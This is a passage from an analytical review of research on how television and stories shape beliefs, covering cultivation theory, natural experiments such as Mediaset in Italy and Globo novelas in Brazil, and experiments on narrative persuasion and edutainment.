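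Hirsch had the stronger argument about method. Researchers who split a sample into enough groups will find an association in some of them, and naming it afterwards doesn't make it a prediction. But researchers can test mainstreaming by choosing the groups in advance and checking whether heavy viewers from different groups are closer in their views than light viewers are. Morgan and Shanahan (2017), in *Television and the Cultivation of Authoritarianism*, report that later studies have consistently found this pattern. For example, liberals and conservatives who watch a lot of television are closer to each other on issues such as abortion than those who watch little. That makes the idea more credible, though heavy viewers may also have other things in common, such as spending more time at home.

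The direction of cause is harder to establish. Frightened people may stay in and watch television, and people in dangerous neighbourhoods have good reason to be afraid and to stay in. In the 1979 survey, adjusting for the characteristics interviewers had recorded reduced the overall correlation between viewing and beliefs about violence from 0.16 to 0.10. Better measures of local crime, for example, might have reduced it further. Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald, who studied this in Canada, thought neighbourhood crime explained the link between viewing and fear. In their data, the association was strongest where crime was high, which Gerbner and colleagues took as evidence of resonance.

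The group's best answer was a study that followed 349 pupils at a school in New Jersey. Those who watched more television in one year were more fearful and mistrustful the next, even after adjustment for IQ, social class and their earlier fear and mistrust. Fear and mistrust also seemed to lead to more viewing. The group replied, correctly, that both effects can occur together, but if they do, the correlation in an ordinary survey overstates the effect of television. One school is also weak evidence for a theory about a whole culture. The clearest sign of mainstreaming in these data, that heavy viewing made unworried boys more fearful and fearful boys less so, came from a calculation on only about 70 boys. Places where television arrived at different times offer a better test of whether viewing causes these beliefs.

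### Estimates and values

Cultivation researchers use "first-order effects" to mean changes in viewers' estimates of how common something is, such as violent crime. Second-order effects are changes in attitudes and values, such as mistrust or the importance of obedience. A viewer can overestimate how many disobedient children come to harm without valuing obedience more, so evidence for first-order effects doesn't establish second-order ones.

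First-order effects are better supported, mainly because researchers have a tested account of how they arise. They also extend beyond crime. *The Role of Television in the Construction of Consumer Reality* (O'Guinn and Shrum, 1997) found that people who watched more television gave higher estimates of how common the possessions and activities of the affluent were. L. J. Shrum, a consumer researcher, attributes such results to people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Hardly anyone knows how many Americans own a yacht, for example, so people guess from the examples they can recall. Heavy viewers recall yachts easily because they have recently seen plenty on television, and they don't discount the fictional ones.

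If heavy viewers' estimates are skewed because they fail to discount examples from television, then reminding them where the examples came from should reduce the effect. The idea of a general "mean world" outlook doesn't predict this. Shrum, Wyer and O'Guinn (1998) tested the prediction in two studies, reported in *The Effects of Television Consumption on Social Perceptions*, by drawing some participants' attention to television before asking for estimates. Among participants who got no reminder, heavy viewers gave estimates closer to the television world than light viewers did, and this gap was smaller among those who were reminded. Differences in personality or neighbourhood can't easily explain this, because a reminder changes neither. *Media Priming and Accessibility*, a handbook chapter, lists several later studies that also support Shrum's account.

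The result suggests that people can correct their estimates when they have a reason to, but this may not be true of their values. In his later work, Shrum treats values as judgements that people form and revise while they watch, rather than work out from remembered examples when an interviewer asks. If that is right, a reminder at the interview comes too late. A label saying that a story is fiction or was made by AI might therefore protect a viewer's estimates more than her values.

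Some of the second-order research closely resembles the opening example of obedient children. Morgan and Shanahan measure authoritarian values by asking which of two qualities is more important for a child to have. In their 2016 survey of 1,053 Americans, 31% chose obedience over self-reliance and 75% chose respect for elders over independence. Their first study of these values, in Argentina in the mid-1980s, just after military rule, found that teenagers who watched a lot of television were more likely to favour authoritarian values over democratic ones. Shanahan later found that American teenagers normally become less authoritarian as they mature, but that heavy viewers changed less.

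If television caused that difference, it did so by preserving values, which is easily mistaken for having no effect. But authoritarian households may leave the television on more, or allow teenagers fewer other ways to spend an evening, which could also explain the difference. Shrum's reminder experiments help rule out such explanations for estimates, but these surveys include no comparable test for values.

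### What the averages show

Researchers have studied cultivation in many areas besides violence. The Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Audience Research* lists work on sex roles, ageing, religion and the environment, and replications in more than a dozen countries. Meta-analyses combine the results of many such studies into one estimate. In *Two Decades of Cultivation Research*, Morgan and Shanahan found an average correlation of 0.09. In the largest analysis, *Television, Continuity, and Change* (2021), Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan combined 3,842 effect sizes from 406 independent samples and found an average of 0.107. The average had remained stable since the 1970s and varied only within a fairly narrow range across the many conditions they compared.

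A correlation of 0.107 is about as large as the one between taking antihistamines and relief from a runny nose, so it could matter in a large population if it were causal. The meta-analysis can't establish causation because most of the studies are surveys. If frightened people watch more television, that would bias all the surveys, and averaging thousands of results wouldn't remove the bias. Hermann and colleagues also found larger effects in smaller samples, a common sign that journals prefer striking results, so the true average may be lower. Michael Morgan, who worked on the meta-analysis, also helped to write *Violence Profile No. 11*, which makes an independent replication more desirable but is no reason to dismiss the figures.

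How researchers measured viewing also made a difference. Since the 1990s, many have asked people how much crime drama or news they watch, instead of how much television. Bilandzic and Rössler (2004) point out that this apparent change in method is a change in theory. Gerbner claimed that the pattern common to all programmes matters, and a researcher who studies fans of crime drama has partly given up that claim. In the meta-analysis, total viewing had a stronger effect than viewing of particular genres, which gives Gerbner some support, but the difference has shrunk over time.

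Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan (2023), in *Cultivation and social media*, combined 460 effect sizes from 66 samples and found an average correlation of 0.123 between social media use and beliefs. Unlike with television, the correlation was higher for specific kinds of content than for general use, perhaps because two people who each spend three hours a day on social media can see quite different things. Correlations were also higher in younger samples and in Asian ones, and lower when researchers measured active use, such as posting. The difference between the 0.123 average and the 0.107 for television is too small to show that social media influence people more, particularly as the studies cover different beliefs.

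W. James Potter, a communication researcher, thinks the steadiness of these figures is a problem. He argued that a maturing theory should explain more over time, but decades of cultivation research had left the effects as weak as they were at the start. Potter (1994), in *Cultivation Theory and Research*, criticised the field's methods, and twenty years later he published a broader critique of the theory. Gerbner had proposed a theory about a whole culture, in which institutions produce a system of messages that shapes the public. Most later studies correlated individuals' viewing hours with their answers to a few questions, and researchers seldom checked what those individuals had watched. In a later article, Potter distinguishes Gerbner's theory, the design of the Cultural Indicators project and the many exploratory studies that use the word "cultivation", and asks which of these can still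 lead to new findings.

Defenders of cultivation research reasonably reply that nearly everybody watched some television and light viewers talked to heavy ones, so comparing the two groups captures only part of television's effect. Gerbner and colleagues had already said that nobody could find a group without television that was otherwise like the viewers. But a survey would look the same if television simply had a weak effect. Potter seems to be right that research has drifted away from Gerbner's theory, but the individual-level studies he objects to include Shrum's experiments, which are the field's best evidence of cause.

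### Personalised feeds

When Gerbner's group wrote in 1980, three networks supplied most of what Americans watched. The group described television drama as an assembly-line product that most viewers watched "nonselectively". On that assumption, viewers all saw the same patterns, so researchers could measure exposure in hours without asking which programs people watched.

The assumption began to weaken long before AI. *Cable and the role of program distribution in media cultivation*, a dissertation, describes how cable television turned a uniform three-channel service into a wide choice of narrowly targeted programming. In *Yesterday's New Cultivation, Tomorrow*, Signorielli, Morgan and Shanahan (2015) look back at cable and the video recorder to argue that the theory still applies. The average association between viewing and beliefs has been stable since the 1970s, which supports their argument.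 Extra channels evidently didn't make the association disappear, perhaps because many carried similar stories.

A personalised feed is a bigger change, since each user gets a different selection. *The Necessary Evolution of Mass Communication Research in a Fragmenting Media Landscape* (Boukes, Metzger and colleagues, 2026) notes that filter bubbles and AI-generated content have cast doubt on the notion of a large, uniform audience. Shrum's mechanism doesn't need such an audience. A person whose feed is full of burglaries will find examples of burglary easy to recall whether or not her neighbours see the same clips. First-order effects should therefore survive, although different users will overestimate different things.

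Mainstreaming is more vulnerable, and as with made-to-order films, much depends on whether feeds differ in more than setting and cast. Heavy users from different groups should still converge if only those details differ, but should move apart if the differences go further. A study that found them moving apart would count against applying the theory to feeds. The social media correlations don't settle the question, because an average correlation doesn't show whether groups have moved closer together.

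Feeds also make it harder to tell whether viewing shapes beliefs. In 1979 a network broadcast the same drama to everyone, and anxious viewers could only choose to watch more of it. A recommendation system learns from what each person lingers over, so an anxious user may get more frightening videos because she was already anxious. Her feed and her beliefs would then match even if the videos had no effect on her.

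Counting hours won't help much either. Morgan and Shanahan asked respondents how much television they watched on any device, including streaming on a laptop. The answers averaged 7.1 hours a day, or about 50 a week, while the ratings company Nielsen reported about 42 a week. The two researchers use such answers only to rank people from light to heavy viewers. Ranking was enough when most people watched the same few networks. To study personalised feeds, researchers would need a record of what each person saw and what they believed beforehand.

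## What happened where television arrived: natural experiments

Surveys of heavy and light viewers can't show whether television changed people or people chose the television that suited them. Economists and political scientists have tried to avoid this problem by comparing places where a channel arrived early with similar places where it arrived late. The programmes were mostly entertainment made to attract an audience, so the results are better evidence about the effects of unplanned patterns in stories than trials of programmes designed to persuade are.

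### Berlusconi's channels in Italy

Italian law banned private television until 1976 and then allowed it only locally. Silvio Berlusconi, a businessman, got around the restriction by having formally independent local stations broadcast the same programmes at the same time. He launched Canale 5 this way in 1980 and had bought two rival networks by 1984. In 1985, about half of Italians could receive the three channels, later called Mediaset, with a good signal. That share rose to 87% in 1987, and nearly everyone could receive them by the end of 1990. Berlusconi entered politics only at the end of 1993, after corruption scandals had destroyed the governing coalition. His party, Forza Italia, led the alliance that won the election three months later.

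*The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2018) studied whether the towns that got Mediaset's channels first voted differently. In newspaper listings from 1983 to 1987, light entertainment filled 63% of Mediaset's airtime and films another 27%, while the public broadcaster RAI gave more than half of its time to news and educational programmes. Mediaset had no news bulletins until 1991, by which time almost every town could receive it. The towns that got Mediaset early therefore had a few extra years of entertainment with no politics in it.

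Early towns were also bigger and richer, so a simple comparison would be misleading. Durante and colleagues put the position, height and power of all 1,710 transmitters from 1985 into engineering software that predicts how a signal travels over real terrain. They then calculated how strong each town's signal would have been without any hills. Two towns at the same distance from a transmitter have the same hill-free signal, but a ridge may shelter one of them. The main equation is

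Vote = β × Signal + γ × SignalFree + controls + area effects + error

Signal is the actual signal strength, and SignalFree is what it would be without hills. The controls include altitude, ruggedness, income and education, and the area effects restrict the comparison to towns in the same electoral district and local labour market. The main result is β, the change in a party's vote share, in percentage points, when the signal is one standard deviation stronger.

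| Election | 1994 | 1996 | 2001 | 2006 | 2008 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on Forza Italia's share (points) | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.20 |

All the estimates except the last are statistically significant. In 2013, the early towns instead gave about half a percentage point more of their vote to the Five Star Movement, a new populist party that was very critical of Berlusconi. Most Italians who could place the party on the political spectrum put it on the left.

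The one-point effect reflects only about three extra years of exposure, since every town had the channels by 1990. Extrapolating to the whole population and decade, Durante and colleagues estimate that Forza Italia would have polled about 1.5 points lower in 1994 without Mediaset's entertainment. This estimate is rough because it assumes that each year of exposure adds as much as the last. Margins of this size can decide elections. On similar assumptions, the centre-right would have won 18 fewer constituencies in 1994 and 61 fewer in 1996.

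The main threat to the result is that towns with stronger signals may also have differed in other ways. Reassuringly, signal strength does not predict how towns voted in the five elections from 1976 to 1992. But it is associated with higher income and more education, even within the same small area, so the estimate depends on adjusting for both. When Durante and colleagues kept only towns of under 10,000 people, which few broadcasters would have targeted, the 1994 effect was still 0.88 points. Nobody recorded who watched Mediaset in the early 1980s, so the study estimates the effect of having the chance to watch. The effect on actual viewers was presumably larger.

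### How the Italian effect came about

In election surveys, a signal one standard deviation stronger raised the chance of voting for Forza Italia by 7.8 percentage points among people who were under 10 in 1985, and by 9.8 points among those who were 55 or over. It had no detectable effect on people between those ages. Children and retired people also watched the most television.

Durante and colleagues think light entertainment affected children mainly by taking time away from reading, study and other demanding activities, rather than through its stories. As a result, they think, children who had early access became adults with weaker skills and less interest in public life. In a 2012 test, those adults scored about 0.25 standard deviations lower in numeracy and about 0.2 standard deviations lower in literacy. They were also 15 percentage points less likely to be interested in politics and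 10 points less likely to belong to a voluntary association. Forza Italia did best among voters with less education and less civic involvement, perhaps partly because Berlusconi used simpler words than his rivals.

The loss of skill was probably smaller than the 2012 test suggests. Only 4,598 Italians of all ages took that test, and the literacy result is barely distinguishable from chance. Durante and colleagues also had military records for about 1.36 million young men, whose average score fell by only 0.02 to 0.05 on a seven-point scale. The share with very low scores rose by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points, from an average of 2.4%. These effects are real but modest, and they can't easily explain a shift of nearly eight points in voting.

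Older viewers changed for a different reason. Those with early access became attached to the channels, and when Mediaset introduced news in 1991, they were 17 points more likely to rely on it. The news strongly favoured Berlusconi. Hardly any of the children were old enough to vote in the first election, in 1994, so the effect then must have come mainly from the older group. The early programmes weren't political, but some of their effect probably came through political programmes that the same viewers watched later.

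Towns that got the channels early were still giving Forza Italia more votes in 2008, over 20 years later, but partly because the children had reached voting age as the older viewers died. The evidence of lasting change in individuals comes from the children, whose test scores still differed some 27 years after 1985.

It isn't clear that anyone's values, in the sense of broad priorities, changed. People in early towns were about six points more likely to agree that politicians only want your vote, and four points more likely to agree that immigrants steal jobs. They did not differ detectably on abortion, the rights of same-sex couples or the legal recognition of unmarried couples, the survey questions closest to values. They also did not rate Berlusconi more highly overall. Durante and colleagues suggest that people in these towns judged him through "a different system of values", but the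 researchers have no direct measure of one.

### Small families on Brazilian television

The evidence that the stories themselves matter is stronger in Brazil. The Globo network had a near-monopoly on producing *novelas*, the soap operas that much of the country watched every evening. For *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2008), La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea coded the plots of 115 novelas broadcast between 1965 and 1999. Of the leading female characters aged 50 or under, 72% had no children and 21% had one. At 1970 birth rates, a Brazilian woman would have had nearly six children over her lifetime.

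Nobody seems to have planned the small families in the novelas as a lesson. The novelas did not deal with family planning, and the military government was more interested in populating its borders than in limiting births. Some of the writers were dissidents who wanted to spread ideas such as women's independence. But La Ferrara and colleagues also give a practical reason for the small families. A typical plot follows four or five households, and if each had six children, there would be far too many characters. This is the closest real example of the obedience serials, since nobody chose the pattern and it arose from storytelling convenience.

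Globo's signal covered 4 of 3,659 areas in 1970, about 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991. Governments awarded broadcasting licences largely as political favours, so there is little reason to think the signal followed falling birth rates. But it did reach the most developed areas first, where women already had fewer children. Women in covered areas had borne about 0.3 fewer children on average than women elsewhere in the same year. When La Ferrara and colleagues compared each area with itself before and after the signal arrived, the difference shrank to about 0.03. About nine-tenths of the original gap was therefore due to which areas Globo reached first.

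The Inter-American Development Bank, where two of the three researchers worked, puts the remaining effect at a fall of 0.6 percentage points in a woman's yearly chance of giving birth, from an average of about 9%. Two more years of schooling was associated with a fall of about the same size. The effect was largest among poorer and less educated women, and there was no clear effect among women under 25. Women still started families at the usual age but stopped having children sooner.

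Births fell soon after Globo arrived, not before, and stayed lower over the ten years that La Ferrara and colleagues tracked, but the yearly gap didn't keep widening. That looks more like a quick, lasting change than slow accumulation. However, other estimates in the same study link more years of coverage to fewer births, so the evidence on this point is mixed.

Brazilian families would have become smaller even without Globo. Between 1970 and 1991, the average number of children that women aged 15 to 49 had borne fell from 2.98 to 2.36. An effect of 0.03 children per woman is about a twentieth of that fall.

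La Ferrara and colleagues looked for signs that the novelas themselves, rather than television in general, had reduced births. In covered areas, the 20 most common names among children born in 1994 included a current novela character's name 33% of the time, compared with 8.5% elsewhere, though only 47 areas in the sample lacked the signal. Births fell more among women close in age to that year's heroines. SBT, a rival network that relied on Mexican and American imports, had no detectable effect on births. La Ferrara and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, which seems right, but an explanation based purely on time spent watching would not predict these patterns.

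Chong and La Ferrara (2011), in *Television and Divorce*, found that the share of Brazilian women who were separated or divorced rose after Globo's signal arrived, and that divorce was more common in the novelas than in real life. Gonzalez (2025) used generative AI to score how empowered the female characters were in Latin American telenovelas from 1960 to 2024. Using Mexican signal data, Gonzalez found that women who grew up with more empowered characters were more likely to go out to work. All of this is evidence about behaviour. A census can't show whether a woman had fewer children because she cared less about having a large family or because she had come to think that small families were normal.

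### Cable television in Indian villages

*The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2009) uses repeated interviews from 180 Indian villages between 2001 and 2003. Cable television reached 21 of the villages during that period, and the paper compares changes there with changes elsewhere. After cable arrived, women were less likely to say it was acceptable for a husband to beat his wife and less likely to prefer sons to daughters. They also reported more autonomy and had fewer children. Jensen and Oster estimate that within two years cable had closed between 45% and 70% of the gap between rural and urban areas on such measures.

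Taken at face value, this is the best evidence that ordinary television can change something close to a value. But values usually change slowly, and this change in views about the place of women was remarkably fast. The women's answers may have changed before their views did. A woman who has seen city families on television may have learned which answer an educated interviewer would approve of, whatever she thinks about a husband's rights. Villages may also get cable when other things are changing, such as incomes or contact with towns. And with only 21 new cable villages, a few unusual ones could strongly affect the result.

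Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2019), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reanalysed the data and reproduced most of the results. But they found no effect on women without education, whereas in Brazil the less educated had responded most. When they rebuilt the survey indexes on what they considered a sounder theoretical basis, the effects on autonomy and tolerance of violence both weakened. They also found errors in how Jensen and Oster had constructed the school enrolment figures, and they doubted that the sample was large enough for firm conclusions. Some change in women's attitudes probably did follow cable, but its size is very uncertain.

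### *The Apprentice* and the American Dream

*The Apprentice* was an NBC reality show in which contestants competed to run one of Donald Trump's companies. For 11 years it presented Trump as a shrewd and decisive boss. *The American Viewer* (Kim and Patterson, 2024) tests whether this won him votes. Kim and Patterson needed a reason for watching the show that had nothing to do with liking Trump, so they used the fact that many people leave the television on when a programme ends. In the 2004–5 season the show followed two popular sitcoms, *Joey* and *Will & Grace*, and they used the sitcoms' ratings to predict how many people in each county saw it. They compared those predictions with Trump's vote in 2016.

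Where the predicted audience was one standard deviation larger, Trump's share of the Republican primary vote was about one percentage point higher more than a decade later. There was no detectable effect in the general election. Kim and Patterson's explanation is that most people vote for their party in a general election whoever the candidate is, while familiarity matters more in a primary with more than ten Republicans.

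The main concern is that counties where people liked those sitcoms may have differed in some other way that later favoured Trump. Kim and Patterson adjusted for income, education, religion and much else. They found that the audience for *Will & Grace* in the same 9 p.m. slot in July 2005 did not predict Trump's vote. They also tested whether *The Apprentice* seemed to help any of the 2012 Republican candidates, before Trump ran, and reported effects close to zero.

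This last check is less reassuring than it looks. The standard errors, which measure how uncertain each estimate is, are about a hundred times smaller for 2012 than for Trump's primary. This suggests the 2012 vote shares were recorded on a scale from 0 to 1 and the primary vote shares on a scale from 0 to 100. If so, the estimate for Mitt Romney, though not statistically significant, is nearly as large as the one for Trump. The estimate for the 2016 general election has a similarly small standard error, so it may not rule out a modest effect either.

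Kim and Patterson also analysed a survey of 916 white voters taken just before the general election. Those who had watched every season were 28 points more likely to support Trump than those who had never watched, after adjustment for ideology and other characteristics. Only 40 respondents had watched every season, and Kim and Patterson note that Trump's supporters may have been more willing to say they used to watch. Even if the effect is real, it is a more favourable attitude to one man, and doesn't show that viewers came to value business success or toughness more than before.

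An earlier series of experiments by Kim comes closer to values. In *Entertaining Beliefs in Economic Mobility* (Kim, 2023), Kim randomly assigned some people to watch programmes like the many American reality shows in which ordinary people get rich through talent and hard work. These viewers came away with more belief in the American Dream and, according to Kim and Patterson, more tolerance of income inequality. Tolerance of inequality is nearer to a judgement about what is fair than belief in the American Dream, which is about how often hard work pays off. Because Kim assigned the viewing at random, the programmes must have caused the difference, but the experiments tested short exposures and can't show whether the change would last.

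### Results that went the wrong way

Most East Germans could receive West German television, which carried advertisements for things they couldn't buy and news that criticised their government. People around Dresden couldn't, because they lived in low-lying country too far from the transmitters. Judging by the content alone, one would have expected support for the regime to be strongest there.

Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller found the opposite. In *Opium for the Masses* (2009), they used surveys from the late 1980s that the East German authorities had kept secret, along with the gap in reception around Dresden. People with access to West German television were more satisfied with life in East Germany and more supportive of its regime. Kern and Hainmueller argue that people watched it mainly for entertainment, which made life under the regime easier to put up with. Regional figures on applications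 to leave the country fit this account. The study depends heavily on one region, so anything else unusual about Dresden could have produced the same result. Fear of giving honest answers would distort the result only if it was greater in some regions than in others.

A dispute over the American reality show *16 and Pregnant* shows why these studies need careful methods. The show, which began on MTV in 2009, followed teenage girls through pregnancy and the first months with a baby. Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine concluded in 2015 that it had reduced teenage births by 4.3% in its first year and a half, about a quarter of the total decline over that period, though some commentators had complained that it made teenage motherhood look glamorous. Because the show had started everywhere at once, they compared places where MTV had already been popular with places where it had not.

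In *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions*, David Jaeger, Theodore Joyce and Robert Kaestner re-examined the data. Places where MTV was popular also differed from other places in ethnic make-up and unemployment, and their teenage births were already following different trends. Once they allowed for those trends, the effect disappeared. They also found an "effect" of the show in years before it aired. The show may still have prevented some births, but Kearney and Levine's comparison can't show that it did.

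The same objection applies in part to the study of *The Apprentice*, since NBC was available everywhere and only audience size varied. The Italian and Brazilian studies are more convincing because some places had no signal, for reasons such as hills and political favours, and the researchers could check that nothing unusual was happening there beforehand.

### Predicting the direction of an effect

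The studies of Italy and Brazil show that entertainment without a message can affect its audience. The effects were about one percentage point of the vote in Italy and a few per cent of births in Brazil, and some were still visible more than 20 years after the channels arrived. These cases are probably not typical, since researchers choose channels that they expect to have mattered and journals prefer studies that find an effect. None of these researchers measured value priorities the way Schwartz does. The evidence is good for effects on behaviour, fair for effects on attitudes and thin for effects on values.

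The content of television programmes was a poor guide to their effects. Brazilian women did come to have families more like those they saw on screen. But nobody watching Italian light entertainment in 1984 would have predicted that it would lead to votes for an anti-Berlusconi party in 2013, and West German television seems to have helped the East German government it criticised. The effect on children's skills also varies. Durante and colleagues cite research by Gentzkow and Shapiro which found that the arrival of television in 1950s America slightly raised test scores.

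The Brazilian result is also easier to explain now than it would have been to predict. La Ferrara and colleagues already knew that births had fallen when they studied them. The same novelas also showed luxury, adultery and rapid social climbing, so someone who had only the scripts in 1970 could have made many plausible forecasts, most of which would probably have been wrong.

The Italian results add a second reason, after Hall's account of how viewers decode stories, not to predict viewers' beliefs from a count of endings. Even if nine in ten endings in a model's serials reward obedience, the serials' main effect might come from replacing what viewers would otherwise have done with their evenings, which no analysis of the scripts would reveal.

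## Stories written to change minds: narrative persuasion and edutainment

Mediaset's light entertainment and Globo's novelas had no agreed message, so researchers had to guess which changes to look for. When a story's message is known, they don't have to guess, and they can also choose at random who receives the story. Psychologists have done this with short texts and film clips, and political scientists and economists with dramas made for charities and governments. These studies give the best available account of how a story changes minds.

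### How a story gets past an objection

Suppose one episode of the serial about obedient children is set on a lake. Eleven-year-old Tomas hears that a friend is stranded on the island. His grandmother tells him to stay ashore because fog is coming, but he takes the boat anyway. Halfway across, he loses an oar and can't see either shore. His grandmother rings a bell on the jetty until he finds his way back, and by then a neighbour has already fetched the friend.

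Psychologists use the term "transportation" for absorption in a story. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, defined it as absorption that takes up attention, feeling and mental imagery, and they developed a questionnaire to measure it. For example, a viewer who starts an episode half thinking about her tax return may forget it, become frightened for a character, and almost feel the cold of a foggy scene. In their first experiment, with 97 participants, people who were more absorbed agreed more with beliefs that fitted the story and liked its protagonists better. People who already agree with a story may find it easier to get into, so Green and Brock later used reading instructions to make some people less absorbed, and those people's beliefs also moved less.

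Absorption matters partly because it can keep people from arguing back. If a newspaper columnist argued that children should do as they are told, the viewer would soon think of exceptions, such as times her own grandmother was wrong. The communication researchers Michael Slater and Donna Rouner proposed in 2002 that people argue back when they notice an argument and set out to judge it. Someone caught up in a story is less aware of the argument. While Tomas is lost in the fog, the viewer wants to know whether he will live, and she would have to step out of the story to object to its moral. She might still object the next morning. Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, add that people will choose to watch a good story even if it carries a message they would otherwise avoid. In a 2024 review, Green and Appel list reduced resistance among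 the possible results of transportation, but they say only that stories change people "at least temporarily".

A story's effect also depends on which character the viewer identifies with. Identification means taking up a character's point of view and wanting what the character wants. If the viewer identifies with Tomas, she feels how frightening it is to have ignored good advice, and if with the grandmother, how painful it is to be ignored. But she might identify with the friend on the island and conclude that loyalty matters more than rules.

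A parasocial tie is a one-sided relationship with a character or performer that feels somewhat like friendship. The viewer has known the grandmother for two years and trusts her. Emily Moyer-Gusé, another communication researcher, argued in 2008 that such ties lower resistance further, partly because people don't feel that a friend is telling them what to do.

Finally, the viewer has watched a disobedient child nearly drown. The psychologist Albert Bandura held that people learn how to act by seeing what happens to others, including fictional characters.

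Real audiences react this way. Paluck reports that Rwandan listeners to *Musekeweya* cried out when a character was beaten and called "hold on dear" to its thwarted heroine. Some nicknamed pretty girls in their community after her and accused killers after the villain.

It is less clear whether stories work better when they are close to the audience's own lives. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, 152 undergraduates read a story about a gay man at his college fraternity's reunion. Those who found it more realistic, or who had relevant knowledge or experience, were more absorbed. But Paluck cites experiments in which fiction influenced people less when it overlapped with their own lives, because they read it more critically. Both findings could be right, since a parent with a disobedient son might be the viewer most absorbed by Tomas's trip and also the quickest to see what is wrong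 with its moral.

### How large the effects are

Two meta-analyses average results across many kinds of stories. Braddock and Dillard's *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (2016) reports correlations between exposure to a story and agreement with it. Rahmani and colleagues combined randomised experiments on film, television and radio from 2009 to 2020, with 77 comparisons involving 24,380 people. In 63 of the comparisons, the control group received no message or an unrelated one. Their effect sizes are in standard deviations, which can be read much like d.

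| Outcome | Braddock and Dillard, r | The same converted to d | Rahmani and colleagues | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.08 to 0.55 |
| Attitudes | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.15 to 0.40 |
| Intentions | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.11 to 0.48 |
| Behaviour | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.01 to 0.41 |
| Priorities | | | 0.16 | −0.13 to 0.46 |
| Perceived norms | | | 0.06 | −0.19 to 0.30 |

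"Priorities" here means how important people think an issue is, which is narrower than a value. Only four studies measured priorities and only eight measured perceived norms, so the estimates in the last two rows are little more than guesses. Braddock and Dillard's figure for behaviour comes from just five studies.

An effect of d = 0.28 would raise the share of people who hold a view from 50% to about 61%. The average cultivation correlation of 0.107 converts to a d of about 0.22, so taken literally, these figures mean that one story has a larger effect than years of heavy viewing. If each story's effect lasted and added to the previous one, years of viewing would have the larger effect. Either most of the effects fade, or other stories cancel them, or the experiments overstate how much stories change views in ordinary life.

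Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.32 in laboratories but only 0.11 in field experiments, where people watch or listen in more ordinary conditions. The interval for the field estimate runs from −0.08 to 0.30, so the effect could be zero. The field estimate is more relevant for predicting the effect of a serial that people watch at home.

One coding rule may also have raised the averages. Rahmani and colleagues counted an effect as positive if it went in the predicted direction. If there was no clear prediction, they recorded the effect's absolute size, which is never negative, so chance differences in those studies would look like persuasion. They don't report how often they did this, but it seems more likely with ordinary films than with purpose-made dramas, because ordinary films often have no stated message.

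Across the studies, stories made to educate had an average effect of 0.23, compared with 0.24 for stories made mainly to entertain. The two kinds may not be equally persuasive, though, because researchers mostly tested the entertaining stories in laboratories and the educational ones in the field. Researchers also chose what to measure after seeing what the film was about, so anyone studying *The Hunger Games*, for example, would know to ask about rebellion.

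Publication bias seems to be less of a problem here than in cultivation research. Rahmani and colleagues searched for unpublished dissertations and did not find larger effects in smaller studies. But comparing small and large studies can't detect outcomes that researchers measured but didn't report. Some failures have been published, including a trial of stories meant to help African-American smokers quit. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, a meta-analysis of 25 studies, found an average effect of only r = 0.063. Audio and video stories had a significant effect in those studies, while printed ones did not.

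A plain argument might persuade people as well as a story does. In 14 direct comparisons, Rahmani and colleagues found an advantage of 0.23 for stories, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.60, so stories may have no advantage. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, another meta-analysis of health messages, found that statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do. The main advantage of stories may be that people want to watch them. Participants in several experiments enjoyed the story more than the equivalent lecture, but none of the 14 comparisons let people choose freely whether to watch.

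None of the outcomes in the table is a value. Rahmani and colleagues note that few of the experiments show stories changing people's broad value orientations. Stories usually changed attitudes about the specific issue they covered.

### The Sabido method

Miguel Sabido, a Mexican television producer, devised the best-known method for edutainment in the 1970s, drawing on Bandura's idea that audiences learn from what happens to characters. A serial written this way has characters who already behave as the makers would like, characters who behave badly, and transitional characters who start out undecided or on the wrong side and slowly change. Over many episodes, the plot rewards the good characters and punishes the bad ones. The transitional characters matter most, because viewers are supposed to recognise their own difficulties in them and want to follow their example.

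To turn the lake serial into this kind of edutainment, a writer could give Tomas a sister who listens to her elders and a cousin who laughs at them, and have him waver between the two. The boat trip would be one of his early punishments. Thirty episodes later he would heed a warning and save someone's life, and the cousin would end up alone. The writer would not need to argue in any single episode that children should obey.

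Sabido's serials could also direct viewers to services. In one episode of *Ven Conmigo* ("Come With Me"), an old man wept because he could finally read his granddaughter's letters, and the epilogue gave details of where to register for adult education. Some 250,000 people then tried to register in one day, according to UNFPA, the United Nations population agency. The timing strongly suggests that the serial had an effect, but it doesn't show that Mexicans had come to care more about education, because many of them may have wanted to learn to read for years and not known where to go.

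### The Tanzanian serial

*Twende na Wakati* ("Let's Go with the Times") was a radio soap opera about family planning and HIV that ran in Tanzania from 1993. The broadcaster did not air it in the Dodoma region until 1995, so that researchers led by Everett Rogers could compare Dodoma with the rest of the study area. GiveWell (2012), an American charity evaluator, tabulated the changes the researchers found.

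| Outcome | Area with the serial, 1993–95 | Dodoma without it, 1993–95 | Dodoma with it, 1995–97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married women using family planning | +10 points | −11 points | +16 points |
| Approval of family planning | +3 points | −6 points | +5 points |
| Belief that one can determine family size | +11 points | +6 points | +19 points |
| Ideal age for a woman to marry | +0.9 years | +0.1 years | +0.2 years |
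| Ideal number of children | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.18 |

About half of the 21-point difference in the first row comes from a fall in Dodoma. It is hard to see why the absence of a radio serial would make women stop using contraception. Something else may have happened there, or the 1993 or 1995 figure may have been a fluke. If the 1995 figure was unusually low, some of the later 16-point rise was probably a return to normal.

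Clinic records are more convincing because they don't depend on what people tell interviewers. The number of contraceptive users per clinic began rising more than twice as fast where the serial aired, while the rate of increase in Dodoma hardly changed. When the serial later aired in Dodoma, the rate there doubled as well.

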